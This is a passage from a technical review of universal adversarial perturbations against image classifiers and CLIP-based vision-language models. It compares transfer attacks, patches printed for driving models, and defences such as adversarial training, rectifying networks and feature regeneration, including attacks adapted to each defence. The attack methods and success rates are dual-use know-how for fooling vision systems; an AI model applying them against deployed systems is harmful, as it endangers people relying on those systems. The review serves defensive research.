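where $R_i$ is a running average of the loss on encoder $i$, $n_i$ is how often the program has chosen that encoder, and $n$ is the total number of choices so far. The first term favours encoders that the pattern does not yet fool, and the second favours encoders that the program has rarely used. After 100 steps with four of 16 encoders per step, an encoder chosen 25 times gets a bonus of about 0.7. That is large compared with $R_i$, which cannot exceed 1 if the program measures similarity by the cosine. Early in the search, the rule therefore comes close to taking turns. This agrees with Huang and colleagues' statement that the selection rule is not the main reason for the attack's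 success.

They report that transfer improves as the collection grows from 16 to 64 encoders, and that their patterns outperform six earlier methods, including TRM-UAP and Fang and colleagues' attack. Their budget is 12 instead of the usual 10. They also find that their simple loss, which compares only image outputs, performs about as well as attacks designed for CLIP. This casts doubt on Fang and colleagues' explanation for why older methods fail, although the two groups used different models. A larger and more varied set of training models may matter more than including the text.

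Huang and colleagues call the result "super transferability" because one pattern works across data sets, models and tasks. The tasks include classification, matching pictures with captions, and answering questions about a picture. However, the models are less varied than the range of tasks suggests, because many large vision-language models use a CLIP encoder to process images. A pattern that disrupts this encoder will disrupt any task that depends on its output.

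These results make it likely that vision transformers share weaknesses with each other and with convolutional networks, at least within the CLIP group. They don't show how large or varied a transformer's family of universal perturbations is, because each run of X-Transfer produces one pattern. Neither the NAG experiments nor those of Hayes and Danezis included a transformer.

Some studies use "universal" in a different sense. In *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2025) use it for a patch optimised for three driving models together. They optimised each patch for a particular scene, so none is a universal perturbation in the usual sense. They tested the models in a simulator, with visible printed patches on a bus shelter and a billboard. In the bus-shelter scene, patches made for one model kept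 73–91% of their success rate on the other two.

The universal patch, optimised jointly against several models, did no better there than a patch made for just one of them, LeapVAD. The universal patch succeeded in 64%, 70% and 64% of cases on the three models, compared with 65%, 72% and 72% for the LeapVAD patch. Each pairing had only five simulated drives, so the differences of one or two points mean little.

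## Experiments that retrain models against many universal perturbations

Experiments on adversarial training differ mainly in where the training perturbations come from and how often the defender replaces them.

### A fixed pool of ten perturbations

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed ten universal perturbations for VGG-F with their iterative algorithm, then trained the network for five more epochs. Each training image stayed clean with probability one half and otherwise had one of the ten perturbations, chosen at random, added to it. They then computed a new perturbation for the retrained network under the usual ℓ∞ limit of 10. This adaptive attack had a fooling rate of 76.2%, compared with 93.7% before retraining.

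Next they computed ten new patterns for the retrained network, trained it for another five epochs, and attacked again. The fooling rate rose to 80.0%. Further rounds did not bring it below the 76.2% measured after the first retraining. That first retraining slightly raised the error rate on clean images.

For each training image, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues kept the universal pattern's direction but scaled it to the smallest length that fooled the network, because they found that adding the full pattern to every image led to more overfitting. The training images therefore lay just across the decision boundary, whereas the attack used one pattern at one size for all images. This mismatch could account for part of the remaining vulnerability.

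The shared subspace suggests another reason. Ten perturbations span at most ten dimensions. If universal perturbations can point almost anywhere in a subspace of 100 dimensions, as the curvature theorem allows, then the network has had no training in at least 90 of them. Removing the ten blocked dimensions from a random direction in the subspace leaves about 95% of its length, so an attacker loses very little.

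The later rounds fit this explanation less well. If every round permanently blocked ten more directions, ten rounds would block a 100-dimensional subspace, and the fooling rate should fall along the way, but it rose in the second round. Perhaps the network lost its resistance to the first ten patterns while it trained on the next ten, or retraining bent the boundary along directions that had been harmless before. Testing the old patterns on the twice-retrained network would help separate these possibilities, but Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues do not report such a test.

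### A new generator in every round

A generator can supply far more than ten patterns. Hayes and Danezis used generators to retrain a VGG-19 network on CIFAR-10 over repeated rounds. In each round they trained a generator against the current network, then retrained the network on images with that generator's patterns added. They reasoned that if adversarial training defends against universal perturbations, the error rate on perturbed images should approach zero over many rounds.

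Over 20 rounds, each retrained network correctly classified nearly all images perturbed by the generator it had just trained on, but a new generator then succeeded against it. Attack success fell by 25% between the first round and the last, after which neither the networks nor the generators improved.

Hayes and Danezis do not state whether the 25% is a relative change or a change in percentage points. If the first round matched the 66.6% error rate they report for the undefended network, a relative change would make the final rate about 50%, and a change in percentage points would make it about 42%. VGG-19 mislabels only about 9% of clean images, so the defence fails in either case.

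Of the retraining experiments discussed here, only this one uses samples from a learned family. However, Hayes and Danezis did not repeat the game with a single perturbation per round or with per-image perturbations, so we don't know how much variety contributed to the 25%. Their generator's outputs were also structurally similar, so the network may have trained on many versions of a few patterns. And as they describe the game, each round used only the newest generator, so the network could have lost robustness to the earlier ones.

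### Keeping every past perturbation

Game theory has a method for players who would otherwise keep chasing each other's latest move. In fictitious play, each player responds to the average of everything the opponent has done so far. Pérolat, Malinowski and colleagues (2018), in *Playing the Game of Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, applied it to a game between an attacker and a defender:

1. The defender starts with the clean training set $D_0$ and a classifier $f_0$.
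2. In round $n$, the attacker looks for the one perturbation $\xi_n$ that causes the highest average loss over all past classifiers, $f_0$ to $f_{n-1}$.
3. Adding $\xi_n$ to every training image gives a new data set $D_n$. The program needs to store only $\xi_n$, which takes as much memory as one image.
4. The defender trains a new classifier $f_n$ to minimise the average loss over all past data sets, $D_0$ to $D_{n-1}$.
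5. After the last round, the defender classifies images with a classifier chosen at random from the whole collection.

In symbols, steps 2 and 4 are

$$\xi_n=\arg\max_{\xi}\frac1n\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}L(f_i,D_\xi),\qquad f_n=\arg\min_{f}\frac1n\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}L(f,D_i),$$

where $D_\xi$ is the training set with $\xi$ added to every image.

Keeping every classifier in memory is impractical, so Pérolat and colleagues use a simplified version with one network. They train it on all the stored data sets, and the attacker computes each new perturbation against this network alone. The network replaces the random choice among past classifiers, so its loss is the average of the losses from all rounds.

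That average gives old perturbations much more weight than new ones, because an early data set appears in almost every round's loss and the newest appears only in the last. With $n=10$, the formula gives the clean images 36% of the total weight, the first perturbation 18%, and the most recent one in the training set 0.9%. If the program follows the formula, the method does nearly the opposite of training on the latest perturbation.

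Pérolat and colleagues tested this version under ℓ∞ limits of 16 on CIFAR-10, 8 on CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes) and 24 on ImageNet, where the network was a ResNet-50. After each round, they measured accuracy under a new perturbation computed for the current network and not yet used in training. The test was therefore adaptive, although every attack used gradient ascent on the training loss.

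On CIFAR-10, fictitious play gave the highest accuracy under attack. Its clean accuracy was slightly lower than with ordinary training but higher than with per-image adversarial training, which adds a separate perturbation to each image. On CIFAR-100, where the budget was half as large, accuracy under attack almost matched clean accuracy. Pérolat and colleagues also report improved robustness on ImageNet. They plot all these results as curves without stating the values, so the gains are hard to compare with other work.

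Per-image adversarial training gave no protection against universal perturbations in their CIFAR-10 test. They attribute this to the perturbation budget of 16, which is larger than usual for that method. A network that resisted every per-image perturbation of size 16 would also resist every universal one of that size, so the training must have failed to produce one.

The most informative baseline would be a network trained only on the latest perturbation. Pérolat and colleagues call this infeasible because computing a new universal perturbation for every training batch would take too long. But fictitious play computes only one perturbation per round of thousands of training steps, so a version that discarded the old perturbations after each round would take no more computation. Without that comparison, it is unclear whether the benefit comes from the stored perturbations or from repeated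 attacks on the current network.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues made no progress over repeated rounds of retraining that kept no patterns from earlier rounds, which suggests that storing old patterns helps. This evidence is indirect because their network, attack and scaling of the patterns all differed from those used when patterns were stored.

### One perturbation updated at every step

A defender can also keep a single perturbation and change it continually. Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Adversarial Training*, look for network weights $w$ that do well under the worst single pattern:

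$$\min_w\;\max_{\|\delta\|_p\leq\epsilon}\;\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N l(w,x_i+\delta).$$

For each batch, the training program first updates the model's weights on images with the current perturbation added. It then moves every value of the perturbation by the full budget $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the batch's average loss, and clips the result to stay within $\pm\epsilon$. This takes about twice as long as ordinary training. A faster variant computes both updates from the same gradient calculation and adds almost no time to ordinary training.

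With steps this large, the description "a single perturbation" is slightly misleading. One step can move a pixel value from zero to the limit, and two can move it from one limit to the other, so the pattern could change completely every two steps. The CIFAR-10 training lasted 80,000 steps, so the network may have been trained on thousands of different patterns, even though the program stored only one at a time.

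Shafahi and colleagues trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ limit of 8, then computed new universal perturbations for each finished model:

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under new universal perturbation | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 9.2% | 86.0 |
| Per-image, one gradient step | 91.4% | 51.0% | 40.4 |
| Per-image, seven gradient steps | 87.3% | 86.1% | 1.2 |
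| Universal, full-budget steps | 93.5% | 91.8% | 1.7 |
| Universal, low-cost variant | 93.5% | 86.1% | 7.4 |

Universal training gives the highest accuracy under attack, 5.7 points above seven-step per-image training. The per-image model scores lower because its clean accuracy is about six points worse, although the attack reduces its accuracy slightly less than the universal model's. On this evidence, both methods protect well against universal perturbations, but universal training preserves more accuracy on ordinary images. Seven-step training also requires about four times as much computation as universal training.

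The iterative algorithm was a weaker attack, leaving the universally trained model with 93.3% accuracy. The gradient method had already been stronger against the undefended networks, so this test adds little.

On ImageNet, Shafahi and colleagues trained AlexNet with a perturbation limit of 10. Universal training raised accuracy under attack from 3.9% to 42.0%, while clean accuracy fell from 56.4% to 49.5%. The variant without the extra gradient calculation reached only 28.3% under attack, so that calculation matters more here than on CIFAR-10. For a ResNet-101, they report 74.4% accuracy under attack, compared with 7.2% for an ordinary network, but they do not give its clean accuracy alongside.

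Shafahi and colleagues did not compare their method with per-image adversarial training on ImageNet because they considered such training impossible at that budget. The new universal perturbations for the hardened AlexNet had little geometric structure. This may mean training removed some of the network's sensitivity to regular textures, though they did not test that directly.

### Perturbations shared by small groups of images

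Per-image training protects against universal perturbations for a simple reason. Let $\rho_{\text{exp}}$ be the average loss on clean images, $\rho_{\text{uni}}$ the highest average loss that one pattern can cause, and $\rho_{\text{adv}}$ the average loss when every image receives its own worst pattern. An attacker who may choose a pattern for each image can always choose the same one for all of them, so

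$$\rho_{\text{exp}}\leq\rho_{\text{uni}}\leq\rho_{\text{adv}}.$$

Lowering $\rho_{\text{adv}}$ therefore lowers an upper bound on $\rho_{\text{uni}}$. But that bound may be far above $\rho_{\text{uni}}$, and then the defender gives up clean accuracy to stop attacks that no universal perturbation can carry out.

*Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* (Mummadi, Brox and Metzen, 2018) lowers the upper bound on the loss from a universal perturbation by making several images share one perturbation during training. The method splits each batch into groups of $s$ images and computes one perturbation per group with several gradient steps. A batch of 128 images therefore receives two perturbations when $s$ is 64, and setting $s$ to 1 gives per-image training. Doubling the group size can never raise the bound, since each perturbation has to serve more images, and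 it leaves the computing time about the same.

The attack also maximises a capped loss, which stops increasing once the probability of the correct label falls below 0.2.

To measure robustness, Mummadi and colleagues search for the smallest ℓ∞ size at which a universal pattern makes the network misclassify 75% of images. The result is an upper limit on the true robustness, because a better attack might succeed with a smaller pattern. The ImageNet experiment uses a subset of 200 classes:

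| Data | Training method | Clean accuracy | Size needed for 75% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 93.25% | 14.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | Shared, groups of 64 | No loss | 22.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | Shared, groups of 64 | 90% | 44.1 |
| ImageNet subset | Ordinary | 77.57% | 8.4 |
| ImageNet subset | Shared, groups of 32 | No loss | 15.0 |
| ImageNet subset | Shared, groups of 32 | 72.74% | 25.6 |

Per-image training did surprisingly well. On CIFAR-10, the required size was only about 5 lower than for groups of 64 at the same clean accuracy. Groups of 8 did about as well as separate perturbations, and preliminary tests suggested little benefit from groups larger than 64.

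The 75% error threshold makes the required perturbation sizes look more reassuring than they are. Random guessing on ten classes gives 90% errors, so a network with 75% errors is already close to useless. A network that reaches this threshold at size 44.1 could still have a high error rate at size 20. The ImageNet sizes may also overstate robustness more than the CIFAR-10 sizes, because the attack used only 20 gradient steps on ImageNet and 200 on CIFAR-10.

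### Comparison with the older defences

Mummadi and colleagues also retrained their CIFAR-10 network with Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' method and with fictitious play. Against Mummadi and colleagues' gradient attack, per-image and shared training both gave better trade-offs between clean accuracy and robustness than either older method. Both also took 189 seconds per epoch, compared with 3,118 for the Moosavi-Dezfooli method and 3,840 for fictitious play.

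A second test used the iterative algorithm to attack the same models at a fixed size of 20. Training with groups of 64 again did best, and per-image training again beat the Moosavi-Dezfooli method. For this attack, Mummadi and colleagues do not claim that per-image training beat fictitious play.

Mummadi and colleagues' result conflicts with that of Pérolat and colleagues, who found per-image training useless. Mummadi and colleagues tried nine training budgets and four weightings of clean and perturbed images, whereas Pérolat and colleagues weighted the two equally. Shafahi and colleagues' seven-step model supports Mummadi and colleagues' result, at least for a budget of 8. Per-image training therefore probably works against universal perturbations on CIFAR-10 when the defender tunes it properly. The ranking of the older methods is less certain, because it depends on how well Mummadi and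 colleagues tuned them.

Mummadi and colleagues suggest that the older methods fail because the network overfits to a distribution of perturbations that stays fixed during training. They also doubt that Shafahi and colleagues' incrementally updated pattern can keep up with a changing network. The full-budget steps partly address that concern, but neither group compared the two methods on the same network.

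### Resistance to added structure

On Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes, Mummadi and colleagues defended a network that labels every pixel with the kind of object it belongs to. The targeted attack tries to make the network output the labels of one particular street scene for any image. The table gives the smallest ℓ∞ sizes at which attacks succeeded:

| Training method | Targeted, separate pattern per image | Targeted, universal | Untargeted, universal |
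|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | About 3 | 19.9 | 8.5 |
| Per-image | 11 | 62.5 | 25 |
| Shared, groups of 5 | 5.9 | 111.7 | 47.8 |

The two defended networks performed about equally well on clean images, although per-image training used a perturbation budget of 8 and shared training used 30. Sharing a perturbation across images seems to let the defender train on much larger perturbations for the same loss of clean performance.

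Shared training protected networks less well than per-image training against perturbations made for individual images. Mummadi and colleagues attribute this to a difference in what the perturbations can do. One made for a single image can weaken that image's edges as well as add new structure, while a universal perturbation has to add structure because it doesn't depend on where each image's edges are. The pattern that finally fooled the shared-trained network visibly contained parts of the target scene.

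This fits the earlier finding that many universal perturbations contain features of a particular class. It also suggests that a defence can target the structure that these perturbations add without addressing other weaknesses. However, Shafahi and colleagues report that their CIFAR-10 models trained against universal perturbations also resisted per-image attacks when the training used a strong update rule.

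In the ImageNet experiment, successful untargeted perturbations spread images over a wider range of wrong labels after either shared or per-image training. The hardened networks therefore seem to rely less on a few dominant labels, which would make it harder for an attacker to exploit one strong class feature.

### An exact case with Gaussian data

Retraining on one perturbation can fail even in a model simple enough to solve by hand. Pope, Balaji and Feizi (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness of Flow-Based Generative Models*, study models that give each input a likelihood score, which should be high for ordinary data. Their simplest model is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $K$. Apart from a constant, the score is

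$$-\tfrac12(x-\mu)^TK^{-1}(x-\mu).$$

Adding the same perturbation $\delta$ to every input lowers the average score by $\tfrac12\delta^TK^{-1}\delta$, because the term that combines $\delta$ with $x-\mu$ averages to zero. For a perturbation of fixed length $\epsilon$, the score falls most along the direction in which the data vary least. If the variance in that direction is $\lambda$, the score falls by $\epsilon^2/(2\lambda)$.

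Refitting the model to the perturbed data moves the mean to $\mu+\delta$ and leaves the covariance unchanged. Pope and colleagues conclude that the same perturbation can attack the new model with the same effect, and that adversarial training therefore fails against universal perturbations.

The calculation is correct if the data move with the mean, so that the attacker adds $\delta$ to inputs that already contain it. But a deployed model would normally receive the original clean data, and adding $\delta$ to those inputs raises the average score because it moves the data to the new mean. Subtracting $\delta$ doubles the distance between the two means and lowers the score by three times as much as the first attack. The retrained model is more vulnerable than the original, though to the opposite perturbation.

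The same model allows an exact comparison of several training methods, which Pope and colleagues do not make. Take 100 dimensions with variance 1 in each, and perturbations of length 3. Fit the model once to perturbed data alone, then attack it with the best new universal perturbation:

| Perturbations in the training data | Fall in average clean score | Further fall under the new attack |
|---|---|---|
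| None | 0 | 4.5 |
| One fixed $\delta$ | 4.5 | 13.5 |
| $\delta$ and $-\delta$, equally often | 0.7 | 4.5 |
| Random directions | 0.2 | 4.1 |
| Separate worst pattern for each input | 5.8 | 2.7 |

Training on both signs widens the distribution along one direction and protects that direction very well, but the attacker can use any of the other 99. The geometric explanation for why a small pool fails holds exactly here. Training on random directions protects every direction, but only weakly, because the variance in each rises by just 9%. Per-image perturbations push every point directly away from the mean and raise the variance by 69%.

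Per-image training has no special advantage here at the same clean score, because random patterns of length 8.3 would give the same fitted model. In this example, the fitted model depends only on whether the source's perturbations cover all directions and on the amount of perturbation. A neural network is more flexible than a normal distribution, which can only shift and stretch. The network might learn to recognise a known pattern and ignore it.

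### Whether samples from a learned family protect better

None of these experiments shows that training on samples from a learned family of perturbations protects a network better than training on single perturbations that are repeatedly updated, or than per-image adversarial training. Mummadi and colleagues list retraining on a generator's output among the earlier defences but did not include it in their comparison.

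The indirect evidence slightly favours the simpler methods. After 20 rounds of retraining against new generators, Hayes and Danezis's network still had an error rate of probably 42–50% on CIFAR-10. Shafahi and colleagues' network had an error rate of 8.2% after universal training. Their attack caused 90.8% errors on the undefended network, so it was not generally weak. But the two studies used different networks, budgets and attacks, so the gap does not measure the value of training on varied perturbations.

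How often the perturbations change may matter more than how varied they are at any one time. In the 20-round game with generators, the generator stayed fixed while the network retrained, whereas universal and shared adversarial training adjusts the perturbations to the current network at every step. Updating the generator after every batch could do the same, and might make its samples more useful than they were in the game.

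A fair experiment would start from the same network for each source of perturbations and compare the results at equal clean accuracy and computing time. The sources would be an updated generator with a diversity term, the same generator without it, the latest single pattern, a stored collection, shared patterns and per-image patterns. The attacks should include the iterative algorithm, direct optimisation and a newly trained generator, because resistance to one attack may not extend to the others.

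Even a successful result would apply only to additive patterns within the tested budget. Zhang and colleagues' GUAP attack also bends the image, which can change pixel values by far more than the usual ℓ∞ limit while the picture looks almost the same. They report success rates of up to 90.9% on CIFAR-10 and 99.24% on ImageNet, and cite earlier experiments in which robustness to added noise was largely independent of robustness to spatial changes. A defender who trains on added patterns would therefore need to test separately against spatial distortions.

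### Reducing shared sensitivity directly

Regularisation can train a network against the whole shared subspace without sampling perturbations. The defender adds a penalty to the training loss to make the network less sensitive to small changes in its input. A Jacobian penalty discourages large first derivatives of the network's outputs, and a curvature penalty discourages rapid changes in those derivatives.

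The singular-vector calculation of Khrulkov and Oseledets indicates which derivatives matter for universal perturbations. Let $M$ be the average of $J_j^TJ_j$ over the images, where $J_j$ is the Jacobian at image $j$. To first order, the average squared length of the output change caused by a perturbation $v$ is $v^TMv$, which is at most the largest eigenvalue of $M$ times $\|v\|_2^2$. A standard Jacobian penalty, the sum of squared derivatives averaged over the images, equals the sum of the eigenvalues of $M$. Since none of these is negative, the sum is at least as large as the largest eigenvalue. Lowering the penalty therefore lowers an upper bound on the shared sensitivity, much as per-image training lowers an upper bound on $\rho_{\text{uni}}$.

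That upper bound can also be very loose. If one eigenvalue is 10 and 3,000 others are 0.1, the sum is 310, and the most dangerous direction contributes only about 3% of it. A penalty on the largest eigenvalue would target the shared direction, which the power method can find. But if several of the largest eigenvalues are nearly equal, an attacker can still use the others after one is reduced, so the penalty would have to cover the whole group.

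A curvature penalty might help because the curvature theorem's upper bound on the length of a universal perturbation grows as the boundary flattens. But shorter perturbations can still exist under a higher bound, and even a perfectly flat boundary can have universal directions.

Such a penalty might also reduce accuracy, because the networks Jetley and colleagues studied relied heavily on their most curved directions, though Li and colleagues' proof suggests that this loss can sometimes be avoided. A defender would have to measure both clean accuracy and accuracy under new universal perturbations, as in the tests of universal and shared adversarial training.

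## Experiments with detectors and correction of perturbed inputs

A defender can also freeze the target model and add a component that detects or removes perturbations. This component usually learns from example perturbations, so it may protect only against the kinds of perturbations those examples represent.

### A rectifying network in front of the classifier

Akhtar, Liu and Mian (2017), in *Defense against Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, built what they call the first defence designed against universal perturbations. Their perturbation rectifying network takes an image and outputs a corrected image of the same size, which goes to the classifier.

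Let $C$ be the frozen classifier, $R$ the rectifying network, $x_i$ a clean training image, and $x_i'$ the same image, either unchanged or with a perturbation added. Training minimises

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N L\big(C(R(x_i')),\,C(x_i)\big),$$

where $L$ is cross-entropy. The error passes backwards through the classifier, as it does when a generator trains, but here it adjusts the weights of $R$. The desired output is the label that the classifier gives to the clean image, even if that label is wrong. $R$ therefore learns to restore the classifier's normal behaviour, not to improve it. The corrected image need not match the clean one pixel by pixel, as long as the label returns.

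For each of three networks, Akhtar and colleagues ran the iterative algorithm until they had 25 perturbations under each size limit. Each fooled the network on at least 80% of images, and no two had a normalised inner product above 0.15. They used 20 for training and kept five for testing.

Akhtar and colleagues expected more patterns to give better protection but found it infeasible to compute more than about 100, so they made synthetic ones. Their procedure starts from zero and adds random positive amounts of randomly chosen training patterns. For the ℓ∞ limit, it stops when the largest pixel change reaches 10 and keeps the result if its Euclidean length is at least the originals' average. This extended the set from 20 patterns to 250. They justify the method by citing the 2017 analysis of shared curved directions, since a sum of known universal perturbations should stay within those directions.

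These 250 patterns serve as the defence's model of the perturbation family and span at most 20 dimensions. Two synthetic patterns shown in the paper have inner products of 0.71 and 0.83 with their closest originals. The synthetic patterns generally fooled the network on fewer images than the originals did, but Akhtar and colleagues report that using them consistently improved the defence.

### Deciding when to correct an image

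Correcting clean images sometimes reduced the classifier's accuracy by 1–2%, so Akhtar and colleagues added a detector. It examines the difference between the rectifying network's input and output. A discrete cosine transform expresses this difference as a sum of waves of different frequencies. A support vector machine, a simple classifier, then uses the strengths of the waves to label the image as clean or perturbed. The target model receives the corrected image only if the detector detects a perturbation.

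They tested the whole system on 10,000 new images, about half of which carried one of the five held-out perturbations. Their main measure is the accuracy on this mixed set divided by the accuracy on clean images. A system that did nothing would score at least 50% on this measure, because half the images are clean. The last column below corrects for this by assuming the clean half keeps its full accuracy. The results are for the ℓ∞ limit.

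| Target model | Images the detector labels correctly | Accuracy kept, mixed set | Accuracy kept, perturbed half (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 97.8% | 95.2% | 90% |
| VGG-F | 98.6% | 92.2% | 84% |
| GoogLeNet | 98.5% | 96.4% | 93% |

The held-out test patterns differ from the training patterns as vectors. If the 20 training patterns were at right angles to each other, at least 74% of a test pattern's length would lie outside the space they span. The rectifying network has therefore learned more than how to subtract 20 known patterns. But the test patterns come from the same algorithm, attack the same network and have the same perturbation budget, so the rectifying network may have learned the texture that this algorithm tends to produce.

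The defence transferred better between some networks than others. A rectifying network and detector trained for VGG-F kept 93.5% of accuracy against CaffeNet's perturbations. When trained for GoogLeNet, they kept only 73.8% against CaffeNet's perturbations and 74.8% against VGG-F's. Akhtar and colleagues conclude that the defence generalises well, especially between similar designs, but the GoogLeNet results support only the claim about similar designs.

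### Repairing the most exposed filters

Borkar, Heide and Karam (2019), in *Defending Against Universal Attacks Through Selective Feature Regeneration*, correct the network's hidden layers instead of the image. They insert small trainable units between the target model's layers and keep the model's own weights frozen.

They first rank the filters in each convolution layer. Each value in a filter's output is a weighted sum of nearby inputs. If $W_m$ contains the weights of filter $m$, and a perturbation $r$ changes the filter's output by $e_m$, then

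$$\|e_m\|_\infty \leq \|W_m\|_1\,\|r\|_\infty ,$$

where $\|W_m\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. With weights that sum to 2 and a pixel limit of 10, no output can change by more than 20. Borkar and colleagues treat the filters with the largest sums as the most vulnerable, so the ranking itself needs no example perturbations.

However, the bound ignores the size of the useful signal. In a plain ReLU network such as VGG-16, multiplying a filter's weights and bias by ten and dividing the next layer's matching weights by ten moves the filter up the ranking without changing the network's labels. The method therefore relies on ordinary training to keep the filters on comparable scales.

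Borkar and colleagues checked the ranking on 1,000 images by cancelling the perturbation's effect in the top-ranked half of the first layer's filters. CaffeNet's accuracy rose from 10% to 56%, compared with 58% on clean images, and VGG-16's rose from 25% to 67%, compared with 69%. This fits Khrulkov and Oseledets' finding that the most effective singular-vector patterns disturb layers close to the input.

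A real defence has no clean copy of the image, so it has to learn how to repair the filter outputs. Each regeneration unit passes the outputs of the top-ranked half of a layer's filters through four small convolution layers with a shortcut around them, and leaves the other outputs unchanged. A network gets at most six units, which train on clean and perturbed images with the usual classification loss. Two units were enough for GoogLeNet to keep 97% of its accuracy on a mixed test set. VGG-16 needed six to reach 96.2%, and adding more lowered the result slightly. Borkar and colleagues think this drop may be due to overfitting.

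### Synthetic patterns with little variety

Borkar and colleagues warn that a defence can overfit when its training perturbations are scarce or too similar. To avoid this, they made 2,000 synthetic patterns from 25 outputs of the iterative algorithm. The procedure starts with $v=0$ and repeats the update

$$v \leftarrow \alpha\,v_{\text{new}}+(1-\alpha)\,v ,$$

where $v_{\text{new}}$ is a randomly chosen original and $\alpha$ a random number between 0 and 1. It stops when $v$ becomes longer than the shortest original. Because $v$ is always a weighted average, it meets the ℓ∞ limit automatically.

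This stopping rule probably removes most of the variety. The average of nearly perpendicular patterns is shorter than the patterns themselves, and an equal mixture of two perpendicular patterns has only 71% of their length. If the shortest original is 5% shorter than the others, and no inner product exceeds 0.15 (the limit that Borkar and colleagues set for their test patterns), a mixture is long enough only if a single original has at least 94% of the weight. The 2,000 patterns would then be close copies of the 25 originals.

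Borkar and colleagues say that making 100 or more varied perturbations with existing attacks, including NAG, can take a prohibitive amount of computation. Both defences therefore modelled the family with mixtures of 20 to 25 patterns from a single algorithm. The claim is true of the iterative algorithm, but a trained NAG generator could have supplied more varied samples without prohibitive computation.

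### Perturbations made by other methods

In their review of earlier work, Hashemi and colleagues write that defences built on a distribution of perturbations are "prone to overfit to a specific adversarial distribution". They are referring to retrained classifiers, including Hayes and Danezis's, and list the rectifying network separately. Mummadi and colleagues make a similar suggestion, but neither remark is evidence about components added to a frozen model. Two later tests of the rectifying network do provide such evidence.

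Mopuri, Ganeshan and Babu (2018), in *Generalizable Data-free Objective for Crafting Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, tested it on GoogLeNet using Akhtar and colleagues' code. Their own attack optimises one pattern to produce strong responses in all layers, here with the help of photographs. They also tried standard image filters, which do not learn from perturbations at all:

| Defence | Accuracy on clean images | Fooling rate, iterative algorithm | Fooling rate, layer-response attack |
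|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.7% | 78.5% | 83.5% |
| Rectifying network | 68.9% | 21.4% | 52.5% |
| JPEG compression, 75% | 67.5% | 42.6% | 61.4% |
| JPEG compression, 50% | 64.2% | 31.4% | 44.6% |
| Bilateral smoothing | 60.3% | 22.7% | 22.3% |

The two attacks differ by 5 points without a defence and by 31 with the rectifying network, so the second attack's greater strength cannot explain most of the gap. Bilateral smoothing, which averages neighbouring pixels of similar brightness, works equally well against both attacks. Mopuri, Ganeshan and Babu conclude that several simple filters outperform the rectifying network. This is correct for the unfamiliar attack, but smoothing lowers clean accuracy by more than 9 points, compared with less than 1 for the rectifying network.

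Borkar and colleagues compared both learned defences on more attacks. Both had been trained only on the iterative algorithm's patterns. The table gives the accuracy retained on a mixed set of clean and perturbed images.

| Target model and attack | No defence | Rectifying network | Feature regeneration |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet, iterative algorithm | 59.6% | 93.6% | 97.6% |
| CaffeNet, Fast Feature Fool | 64.5% | 72.9% | 94.1% |
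| CaffeNet, NAG generator | 67.0% | 66.0% | 84.0% |
| CaffeNet, singular vectors | 81.5% | 73.2% | 91.4% |
| ResNet-152, iterative algorithm | 67.0% | 83.4% | 98.2% |
| ResNet-152, Poursaeed and colleagues' generator | 64.0% | 77.4% | 92.2% |
| ResNet-152, gradient attack | 67.1% | 82.3% | 97.6% |

The rectifying network lowered accuracy on images perturbed with singular vectors. It kept 93.6% of accuracy against the iterative algorithm, which implies that it keeps at least 87% on clean images. It can therefore have kept at most 59% on images perturbed with singular vectors, compared with 63% for the undefended network. The rectifying network's performance also depends on the size of the perturbations it was trained on. When the iterative algorithm's limit rose from 10 to 15, the share of accuracy it kept fell from 93.6% to 60.3%, close to the 54.3% kept without any defence, while feature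 regeneration still kept 95.2%.

These results are good evidence that the rectifying network overfits. Feature regeneration generalises much better, although its training patterns were probably no more varied, so its advantage more likely comes from repairing hidden layers than from a better model of the family of perturbations.

NAG's patterns are a partial exception. If clean images keep their full accuracy, feature regeneration keeps about 68% of accuracy on images perturbed by NAG, compared with 95% on those perturbed by the iterative algorithm. The NAG patterns in this test also seem to have been weaker than the published ones. The undefended CaffeNet still classified about 19% of the perturbed images correctly, whereas NAG's published fooling rate leaves fewer than 4% of labels unchanged. Both figures could hold for the same patterns only if the perturbation changed the predicted labels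 of more than 15% of images from wrong to right, which is implausible. The full-strength generator might lower accuracy further.

Feature regeneration also worked unevenly against perturbations made for other networks. A pattern made for VGG-16 lowered CaffeNet's accuracy from 56.4% to 43.1%, and the defence raised it only to 45.7%. On ResNet-152, a VGG-16 pattern lowered accuracy from 79% to 62.6%, and the defence raised it to 76.3%. Borkar and colleagues' claim that their defence generalises to attacks built for other networks is therefore too broad.

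### Attackers who know about the defence

In all the tests so far, the attacker computed the perturbation for the undefended classifier. Mummadi and colleagues criticise the rectifying network for relying on the attacker being unaware of it, and raise the same objection to a detector by Ruan and Dai, which adds "shadow" classifiers to identify and reject perturbed images. Akhtar and colleagues concede in a footnote that the combined network can be vulnerable to stronger attacks if the rectifying network is not secret, but add that their detector would find stronger perturbations more easily.

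Borkar and colleagues tested the rectifying network on CaffeNet by giving the iterative algorithm full access to both the classifier and the defence, with the usual ℓ∞ limit of 10. The resulting perturbation fooled the defended classifier on 87% of images, compared with 90% when the algorithm attacked the undefended classifier. The rectifying network therefore gives almost no protection against an attacker who can account for it.

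Akhtar and colleagues' detector would not necessarily help, because it only decides whether the classifier receives the corrected image. If a perturbation still fools the classifier after correction, detecting it does not restore the correct label, so the system would have to reject the image or ask a person to check it.

Against feature regeneration, the same attack reached a fooling rate of at most 42%, even after 600 passes over its images. This is an improvement, but the comparison with the rectifying network is uneven because the added regeneration units had received extra training on perturbations computed against the defence itself, and the rectifying network apparently had not. That extra training is a form of adversarial training, so the result does not show how much of the improvement came from repairing filters and how much from training on new attacks.

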